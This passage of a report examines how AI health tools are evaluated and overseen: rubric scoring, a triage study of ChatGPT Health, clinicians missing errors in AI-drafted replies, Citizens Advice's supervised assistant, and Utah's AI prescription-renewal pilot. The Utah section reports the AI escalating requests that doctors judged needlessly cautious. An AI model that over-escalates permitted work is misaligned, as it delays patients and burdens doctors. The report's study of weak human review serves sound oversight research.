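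The reply scores 6/24, or 25%. If it left out the advice to wait but still didn't mention emergency care, it would score 14/24, or 58%, despite omitting the most important instruction. If the physician had given emergency care 5 points instead of 10, the same reply would score 14/19, or 74%. A company that cares most about missed emergencies should therefore report the emergency care criterion separately as well as the total.

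Averages can hide rare failures in the same way. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than average, and that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

Physicians only have to write a rubric once, because an automated judge can apply it to every new version of the model. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard for a judge, but it doesn't show that the physicians thought of every important criterion. Longer answers also have more chances to meet criteria, and a later version of the benchmark, HealthBench Professional, adjusts its scores for length.

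### The feedback behind ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and data from fitness apps. The company says it is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. In its launch announcement, OpenAI says more than 260 physicians gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years, across 30 areas, which averages about 2,300 times each. The feedback shaped how the model explains things and how urgently it tells people to see a clinician. OpenAI used HealthBench to evaluate the model. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say what counts as one piece of feedback, which could be anything from a quick rating to a rewritten answer.

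Results for ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's later product for doctors, depended heavily on the cases and criteria used. Before launch, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations drawn from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Another test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric (*InclusionMed*, 2026). The product scored 59.0 out of 100 on it, while answers written by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*.

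The two results are compatible. A safe, accurate answer can still miss many points on a detailed rubric, and OpenAI chose the benchmark's examples partly for difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. But the two figures give very different impressions of the product when read separately.

### The Mount Sinai test

Two days after ChatGPT Health launched, researchers led from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, began testing whether it told people to seek care urgently enough. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reports the results. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without measurements such as blood tests, which made 60 vignettes (short case descriptions). They sent ChatGPT Health 16 variations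 of each vignette, producing 960 answers. The variations changed the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care.

The prompt told ChatGPT Health to explain its advice in up to 150 words, choose one of four levels of urgency, and state its confidence. It also told the system to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians on the research team had set the correct levels from medical guidelines, with a kappa of 0.90. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and for the other half the physicians accepted two adjacent levels. These are the results for the first half:

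| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The last row is the source of the widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. The 52% is 33 of 64 answers to four vignettes, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the version with measurements, the asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and scored far below their personal best on a breathing test. In several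 answers, ChatGPT Health treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

One of the journal's reviewers objected that four vignettes were too few for such a prominent claim. The researchers then tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across both sets, the error rate was 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the researchers chose the conditions. The same reviewer noted that 16 variations of a vignette provide much less evidence than 16 different cases when the variations hardly change the answer.

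In the borderline cases, the advice changed in 13.3% of answers when friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Race and gender made no statistically significant difference, although there were too few errors to rule out an effect.

The researchers also counted how often a "Help is available" banner with a link to a US crisis line appeared in seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with two versions. The banner appeared at least once in only four of these 14 vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it appeared more often when the patient had not mentioned a method than when they had. Their supplementary data support this only weakly. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) when the patient had thought of a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they had not. All 16 came from a single vignette, and the patients described passing thoughts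 of an overdose rather than settled plans.

The banner's inconsistency is clearer. In one scenario, the patient had thought of a method. The banner appeared all 16 times when the message had no laboratory results and never when it included normal ones, although the results have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. A missing banner doesn't mean that the written advice was wrong. In the psychiatric cases with one correct level of urgency, only one answer in 64 recommended too low a level.

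The system's stated confidence would not have helped a reviewer find the errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for incorrect ones, and the researchers found no significant link between confidence and correctness after allowing for differences between vignettes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 errors in which a chatbot under-triaged a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots gave a high confidence rating every time, so a company that escalated only low-confidence answers to a clinician would have missed all 23.

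### OpenAI's reply and a later re-test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go and was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In ordinary use, the chatbot can ask whether the inhaler is helping and change its advice after the user replies. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, easier than real use, because clinicians had written complete, well-organised descriptions.

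Some evidence supports their view. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from UCSF CODEX, a diagnostic research centre at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses another study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information. Some users left out details or misunderstood the first answer. That study did not test ChatGPT Health, so it can't settle the dispute, but it suggests that conversation with a real user can introduce errors as well as correct them.

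Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the effect of the exam-like prompt. They ran the 60 vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the 16 variations. They used the original wording and a version rewritten in a patient's style, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two automated judges converted the written answers to letters. The table shows the results for the same four emergency vignettes:

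| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Written answer | 35% |
| Patient's style | Written answer | 50% |
| Patient's style | One letter only | 21% |

The written answers did not tell patients in danger to stay at home. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Sixty percent of all the written answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

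These results support part of OpenAI's objection, since the form of the answer can greatly change the error rate. They don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying models instead of the product. Each format also produced new answers, so they could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring. They withdrew a claim from an earlier version of their paper that more natural conversation generally restores the models' performance. The patient could not reply in any of the formats, and the researchers call a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment.

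Their re-test also raises doubts about the answer key. A physician outside the Mount Sinai team reviewed 24 of the written answers, then reviewed the 15 most disputed ones again. The physician's own urgency rating fell within the official range for only six of those 15. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. The three Mount Sinai physicians agreed closely with each other, but all three were study authors who had worked from the same guidelines, so their agreement could not replace an outside opinion.

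### What outsiders can check

When OpenAI later opened the health feature to all US users, Ashley Alexander, its vice-president of health products, said the latest GPT-5 models correctly recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* quotes her giving the same figure for avoiding unnecessary emergency referrals. The Mount Sinai figure for correct emergency advice was 48%. The newer models may well be better, but OpenAI's test also used different cases and criteria. Alexander did not say how many emergencies the test contained or how many resembled the asthma case, where the danger is less obvious than in a stroke.

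HealthBench and HealthBench Professional are public, so outside doctors can read a rubric and object to a criterion or the points assigned to it. For the sensitive conversations, OpenAI published percentages and a few sample answers but kept the evaluations it developed with clinicians for internal use. Outside psychiatrists therefore can't independently label the 677 graded answers about psychosis and similar conditions to check the reported 39% improvement.

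Because the Mount Sinai researchers released their prompts, answers and code, Fraile Navarro and colleagues could trace most of the emergency errors to asthma and challenge the official answer for that case. OpenAI could allow a similar check by giving independent clinicians a random sample of its graded answers with the labels hidden. The clinicians would need a new sample after each major model update, since labels on the old version's answers are little help in finding mistakes that only the new version makes.

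## Hospitals and Citizens Advice: people approve AI drafts before use

When patients write to their hospital, a model may draft the reply, but a doctor or nurse decides whether to send it. Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on issues such as benefits, debt and housing, adopted a similar rule for the answers its AI assistant writes for advisers. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, read its health answers before any clinician can check them. Approval before use works only if busy people read plausible drafts closely enough to notice errors.

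### How a draft becomes a reply

Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, where patients can message their care team, request medicines and ask about test results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that messaging rose to 157% above its pre-pandemic level and has stayed high, so clinicians often answer messages after working hours. More than 100 health systems now use generative AI to help with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

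Most live trials have used software from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. When a message arrives, the software sends it to a language model with instructions, which the hospital has often adapted, and sometimes with part of the patient's record. The model's draft reply then appears in the clinician's inbox. The clinician can send it unchanged, edit it, or discard it and start with a blank reply.

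Suppose a patient asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner before having a tooth removed. A model can write a general answer from the message alone, but the right advice depends on the drug, the reason for taking it and the dentist's plans. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some from drafts. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations.

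### Reading time and writing time

The two best-known early studies, both from 2024, found no clear time saving from AI drafts, although hospitals had hoped for one. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* covered 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. The drafts were associated with longer reading times, longer replies, and no change in writing time. The physicians still valued them as a compassionate starting point.

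Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied AI-drafted replies to patient messages at Stanford. The five-week trial involved 162 clinicians, who used the drafts 20% of the time on average, according to *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*. Reply times did not change, but the clinicians' score on a four-question measure of workload fell from 61 to 47, according to *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout*. Editing may be less tiring than writing, but the lower score could also mean that clinicians were thinking less about each reply.

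*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch hospital study from June 2025, helps explain why faster writing may not save time overall. Clinicians used the draft as a starting point for 58% of messages. When they used more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of it ended up in the reply. They wrote these replies faster than replies started from scratch, but spent longer reading before they began. The total time was almost the same, at 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, and if they did so mainly for easy messages, the comparison makes the drafts look more efficient than they were.

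Researchers at New York University found that AI drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports their warning that reviewing and editing the drafts could cancel out this saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 AI-draft studies published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all the ones they used, and did not consistently save time.

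Low use matters because a clinician may spend time reading every draft but saves typing only on the ones they use. Suppose, with invented times, that reading a draft takes 20 seconds and using it saves 60 seconds of typing:

average saving per message = (share of drafts used × 60 seconds) − 20 seconds

Clinicians lose 8 seconds per message if they use 20% of the drafts, break even at one third, and save about 15 seconds at 58%. They could also break even at a lower rate by reading less carefully, so a hospital that sees reading times fall should find out whether the drafts have improved or the checking has got worse.

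Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system. The researchers compared AI-written replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing a reply. Comparing texts shows how much a doctor might change, but not how long the changes take.

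Hospitals may get better drafts by running their own models. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated draft replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. Drafts from two models managed by the institution scored higher than Epic's, and the clinicians expected to edit them less. The largest gains were in completeness and empathy, with smaller differences in correctness. Some of the clinical recommendations still raised concerns, and the researchers considered human review necessary. Better drafts could make that review less thorough, because clinicians with little to rewrite have less reason to read every line.

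### The Biro simulation

Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians notice serious errors in drafts, in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts and edited the drafts before "sending" them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

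- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, one of the emergencies in the Mount Sinai test.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each of the 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Medical Economics reports that only five noticed the ketoacidosis.

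Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that assumed every edited draft had been checked would have counted these as successful reviews. The edits would also have been misleading as labels, because an engineer comparing the draft with the sent version would have seen changed wording but no sign of a medical mistake.

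Nineteen of the 20 physicians found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them, and 15 considered them safe to use. Their good impression was understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error, but it did not help them identify the four drafts with serious errors.

The simulation was so small that if 13 of 20 physicians missed an error, the true miss rate for that draft could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The physicians were writing to invented patients, so they may have checked less carefully than they would for someone they knew. But a real working day brings more messages and interruptions, which may make errors easier to miss. All 20 worked from drafts, so the simulation didn't measure how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own reply.

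Sharma and colleagues also observed automation bias, although the drafts in their study were generally accurate. The study had fewer doctors and a different design, so it supports the concern but doesn't confirm the miss rates. If those rates held in practice, a clinic whose drafts were seriously wrong 2% of the time would send about 13 faulty replies per 1,000 drafts.

### Why attentive experts miss errors

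Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. This problem could be worse in a system that makes fewer errors, because reviewers have even less reason to expect one. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* discusses the same risk for bank staff who check AI output. In it, the consultant Leigh Coney argues that experts work quickly by recognising familiar patterns. Even a wrong AI draft usually has the professional tone, sensible structure and plausible conclusion that experts associate with an acceptable document, so they don't look further.

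A draft also influences how the clinician reads the patient's message. For example, vomiting fits both a stomach virus and diabetic ketoacidosis. A doctor who reads the message first may consider both, but a doctor who has just read a draft about stomach viruses may only check whether the message fits that explanation. This is called anchoring, where a person's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see. Biro and colleagues suggest similar effects, in which physicians assumed the AI agreed with them or failed to consider another diagnosis.

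Omissions are especially hard to notice because the draft contains no false sentence to correct. The reply about stomach viruses could have been accurate for another child. To find the error, the physician had to think of a diagnosis the draft didn't mention, which takes more time than correcting a sentence. Biro and colleagues also point to burnout and workload. In American Banker, Elaine Duffus of the information company Wolters Kluwer says staff will probably defer to the AI if their employer rewards speed.

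A study of mammogram readers gives more direct evidence on attention. The AI tool they used is not generative, as it marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray instead of writing text. Taib and colleagues, led from the University of Nottingham, compared readers with and without the tool on 60 mammograms, chosen to include 14 where the tool missed a cancer and 14 where it raised a false alarm. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports these results for the cases where the tool was wrong:

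| Tool's error | Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | Cancers the readers found | 71% | 39% |
| Missed a cancer | Eye fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Raised a false alarm | Cases the readers correctly cleared (median) | 21% | 39% |

When the tool missed a cancer, the readers were much more likely to miss it too. Their eyes also settled on fewer points, which Taib and colleagues interpret as a less thorough search. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the share of cancers found fell by almost half, so less searching probably explains only part of the drop in detection. Some readers may have looked at the right area and been reassured because the tool had not marked it.

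False alarms did less harm. Readers with the tool correctly cleared more of the falsely marked cases than readers without it, so they could disregard a wrong mark. An AI draft that fails to mention a blood clot is more like the missed cancer than the false alarm, because nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to look for the clot.

The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, so the rarity of errors alone can't explain the missed cancers. The readers had limited experience of using AI, and the study tested only one company's software. Even so, the study included a comparison with unaided reading, which the Biro simulation lacked.

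### Ways to catch more errors

Coney recommends planting errors in AI outputs from time to time, recording whether reviewers find them, and sharing the anonymous results with the team. American Banker presents this as advice and reports no trial of it. Planted errors would at least let a hospital estimate how many real ones get through. Suppose a clinic handles 2,000 drafts in a month and mixes in 40 more with known errors. The clinicians find 28 of the 40, or 70%, and also correct serious errors in 35 real drafts:

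estimated number of faulty real drafts = errors found / catch rate = 35 / 0.70 = 50

About 15 faulty drafts therefore went out. The estimate is rough, because a catch rate based on 40 planted errors has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That uncertainty alone means the number could be anywhere from about 7 to 28.

The method works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. If the clinic plants obvious spelling mistakes, the catch rate will look too good and the estimate of missed errors will be too low. The planted set should therefore include omissions, such as a missing instruction to go to hospital. The software must also stop a planted error from reaching a patient when the clinician misses it. At about two and a half minutes per message, as in the Dutch study, the 40 drafts would take clinicians 100 minutes in total.

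It is less clear that planted errors keep people alert. The mammogram readers missed cancers even though the tool was often wrong, so more frequent errors may not be enough. Telling reviewers which errors they missed may help more, because it shows them what to look for.

A hospital could also ask clinicians to judge a message before they see the AI's draft. For example, a nurse could read the message and choose "emergency", "appointment" or "advice only", and the software could warn the nurse if the draft recommended something less urgent. The mammogram results give some reason to try this, although Taib and colleagues did not test it. Unaided readers found more of the cancers that the tool missed, but they were also worse at recognising its false alarms. The extra step takes time, so it makes most sense for messages that describe new symptoms.

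Highlighting uncertain claims can show clinicians where to look, but highlights based on a model's stated confidence could leave many errors unmarked. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Clinicians might also read unmarked text less carefully. Highlighting can't mark a warning that the draft leaves out, but a separate check against the patient's message could show whether the draft addresses each symptom.

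Sharma and colleagues had ophthalmologists edit drafts in two ways, either changing the text themselves or telling the model what to change and having it rewrite the answer. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. A doctor who asks for a rewrite therefore needs to read the whole new version, including the parts that were correct before.

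In an editorial on the mammogram study, radiologist Paola Clauser warned that mammogram readers used to a reliable AI may not notice when a software update makes it worse. She recommended that each institution regularly test its system on separate cases that represent its own patients. Coney suggests auditing outputs that reviewers have already approved, rotating the work between teams, and occasionally bringing in outside experts, who may notice recurring errors that the usual reviewers have come to accept.

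### Caddy: a supervisor checks the adviser's answer

Before Caddy, a trainee at Citizens Advice who had a difficult case asked a supervisor for help by chat. As demand grew, supervisors could not keep up and clients waited longer. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence developed Caddy with the Citizens Advice group covering Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how the pilot worked:

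1. The adviser asks Caddy a question about the client's problem.
2. Caddy searches approved sources, which in the pilot were GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own website, and drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor approves or rejects the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and can add comments or corrections in a text box.
4. The adviser receives the approved answer with any added context, and explains it to the client.

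If the supervisor rejects the answer, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to *Introducing Caddy*, the developers' documentation. The client never communicates with Caddy. A second person approves each answer, much as software teams approve code changes, whereas in the hospital inbox the same clinician usually checks and sends the draft. Caddy also produces clearer labels than hospital edits do, because the supervisor must either approve or reject the answer.

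Six local offices took part in the pilot. The government's summary, *Caddy*, reports that in a randomised trial 80% of the answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. With Caddy drafting answers and supervisors checking them, advisers got a response in about four minutes, compared with ten before, according to Stanford Law School. That time covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how long the supervisor spent on each answer. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue.

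Stanford Law School treats the 80% approval rate as an accuracy rate, but accuracy could be higher or lower. A supervisor may revise a correct answer to add something useful for that client. Supervisors can also approve wrong answers, as the physicians did in the Biro simulation. If supervisors stopped two thirds of the wrong answers and never stopped a right one, a 20% rejection rate would mean that 30% of all answers were wrong, and one in eight approved answers would contain an error.

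The pilot showed that Caddy handled vague questions badly, so the team planned to have it ask follow-up questions and to train advisers to write clearer queries. Caddy's two sources did not cover some specialised benefit and debt cases, so the team considered adding more sources. It also planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without another review. Supervisors would then not have to check the same answer repeatedly, but someone would have to withdraw an answer when a benefit rule changed.

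Waiting for a supervisor was still a bottleneck, and some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves. During the pilot, Citizens Advice required a supervisor to review every answer. By September 2026, more than 40 local offices were using Caddy, and the government page *Building better frontline services* described it as sending answers for human checks "when needed". The page also gives a 90% approval rating, but this measures advisers' opinion of the tool, so it can't be compared with the 80% of answers that supervisors approved. If supervisors now review only some answers, their approval rate doesn't measure the quality of the others.

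## Utah: doctors review AI prescription renewals, then step back

Citizens Advice first had a supervisor check every Caddy answer and later moved to checks "when needed". The US state of Utah has planned a similar reduction for an AI system that renews prescriptions. Doctors first approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, then check renewals after they have gone out, and eventually read only a sample.

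The system belongs to Doctronic, a company with a health chatbot and a network of doctors who see patients by video. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy granted the waiver; it can suspend particular rules for a company while the state collects evidence. The Office and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

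### How a renewal works

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries the parties' signatures despite its title. It lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, asthma inhalers, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. A request goes through these steps:

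1. The patient confirms that they are in Utah, names the drug, chooses a pharmacy, uploads an ID and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).
2. The patient photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. Doctronic searches Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule.
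4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new symptoms or other changes in health. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, and any laboratory tests the patient should have had.
5. The AI recommends the renewal or escalates the request to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The AI must escalate any case that involves conflicting information, falls outside clinical guidelines, or suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. An automated judge also reviews every conversation.

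The questions matter because the pharmacy database doesn't show everything a patient takes. For example, a patient on the blood thinner apixaban might start taking ibuprofen bought at a supermarket. Taking both raises the risk of bleeding, but the database wouldn't show the ibuprofen, so the AI would learn about it only by asking.

### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
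|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Doctors continue to handle escalated requests in every phase.

Published accounts disagree about the first threshold. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same number. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so 250 prescriptions in each would total 2,250.

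Sources also disagree about the later phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for those 1,000 patients. The Office's director can amend these terms in writing, but in April 2026 the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* still described phase two as a review soon after each prescription.

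To end phase one, the state requires Doctronic to show consistent safety as well as reach 250 patients. The agreement lists what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing score.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months, all from phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the main figures from the state's data sheet. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

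For every 100 requests, this gives:

| Outcome | Calculation | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, doctor agrees | 72 × 0.91 | 65.5 |
| AI recommends renewal, doctor wants more information | 72 × 0.09 | 6.5 |
| AI escalates, doctor agrees | 28 × 0.69 | 19.3 |
| AI escalates, doctor finds it overly cautious | 28 × 0.31 | 8.7 |

The precision of the escalations is 69%, well above the 15% in the worked example at the start of this report, so doctors have good reason to take each one seriously. The table also gives a rough estimate of how much the AI missed. The doctors judged that about 26 in 100 requests needed more than the AI could settle (19.3 + 6.5), and the AI escalated three quarters of these.

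When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor read the case. Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases, which means the second doctor approved about six of every nine renewals that the first had held back.

The 91% is a better guide than the 99% to how often one doctor would approve the AI's recommendation. The second doctor did not re-read the renewals that the first had approved, so a second opinion could only raise the approval rate. Two doctors who each approved 91% of renewals at random would also reach 99%, because both would hold back the same renewal only 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8% of the time.

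These figures also give a rough estimate of how well the doctors agreed with each other. If the second doctor, like the first, would have held back 9% of all renewals, then both would hold back 3%, each would hold back another 6% alone, and both would approve the remaining 85%. They would agree on 88% of renewals, but with a kappa of only about 0.27. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That fits this estimate, but it is weak reassurance if the doctors often disagree about which renewals to hold back.

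The doctors also relied on the information the AI had gathered. They could notice a missing laboratory result, but they couldn't know about ibuprofen the patient never mentioned. According to Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews behind these results.

### Escalations as workload

In phases one and two, doctors read every request. In phase three, for every 100 requests, they would still handle the 28 escalations but would read only 5% to 10% of the 72 renewals, or about four to seven. Their total would fall from 100 cases to between 32 and 35. The nine or so needless escalations would outnumber the renewals sampled for safety. Each would probably also take longer than a sampled renewal, because the doctor has to make the decision while the patient waits for the medicine.

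Halving the needless escalations would allow the phase-three sample to rise from 10% to about 15% without adding reviews, even counting the extra renewals that the AI would then issue. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. The state is less eager to make that change, and its data sheet calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

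Tuning could also make the AI send requests to the pharmacy that it was right to escalate. Suppose a new version drops half of the needless escalations but also 5% of the justified ones. Doctors would handle about five fewer cases per 100 requests, but one request in 100 would go to the pharmacy when a doctor would have held it back. In phase three, a 10% sample would include only a tenth of those. Doctronic could test for this beforehand by running the new version on escalated cases that doctors have already labelled and counting how many justified ones it still escalates.

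Retuning the AI to approve more requests also weakens the case for reducing review, because the phase-one results come from a more cautious version. The retuned version needs a new set of reviewed cases.

### What a run of cases without errors can prove

Suppose phase one ends with no serious errors in 250 reviewed renewals. The usual upper limit on the true error rate is the rate at which a run of 250 correct renewals would happen only 5% of the time:

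(1 − error rate)^250 = 0.05, so error rate ≈ 1.2%

The upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. For 1,000 renewals without an error, that is about 0.3%.

This calculation assumes that doctors notice every error. The physicians in the Biro simulation caught only about a third of the faulty drafts. If Utah's reviewers did no better, the limits would be three times as high:

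| Renewals reviewed, no errors found | Limit if doctors catch every error | Limit if doctors catch one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Doctors may also review fewer renewals than there are patients. If 250 patients made one request each and the AI escalated 28%, doctors would review only 180 recommended renewals, and the limit would be 1.7%. Some patients return with second and third prescriptions, which adds renewals, but several renewals from one patient provide less evidence than the same number from different patients.

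A larger problem is that 250 patients are very few for 192 drugs. The list includes five drugs that prevent blood clots, such as apixaban. If patients were spread evenly across the list, only six or seven of the 250 would take one of these five. Even if seven renewals were all correct, the error rate for that class could still be as high as about 35%. The rule that Becker's Hospital Review described, with 250 prescriptions in each class, would lower that upper limit to 1.2% for each class.

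Phase two would give more evidence, but patients could receive bad renewals before a doctor reviewed the decisions. If 1,000 patients each made one request and the early results held, 720 renewals would go straight to pharmacies. The first doctor would want more information about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither of two doctors. The risk is usually lower than with a new prescription, because the patient already takes the drug. But a patient with new bleeding needs someone to intervene quickly, and the agreement sets no deadline for the phase-two reviews.

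In phase three, suppose that one renewal in 1,000 is wrong and Doctronic issues 10,000. A 10% sample contains 1,000 renewals, and the chance that at least one of them is wrong is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

With a 5% sample, the chance falls to 39%. Even the larger sample would contain only one of the ten wrong renewals on average.

A sample set as a percentage can also be too small to detect a sudden change. If Doctronic issued 1,000 renewals a month, doctors would read 50 to 100 of them. If a software update then made errors five times as common, at one in 200, even a sample of 100 would have only a 39% chance of containing an error in the first month. The state could set a minimum number of monthly reviews and return to full review for a time after each major update. It could also add reviews for high-risk drugs, choosing those cases by expected value instead of at random.

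### The doctors' objections

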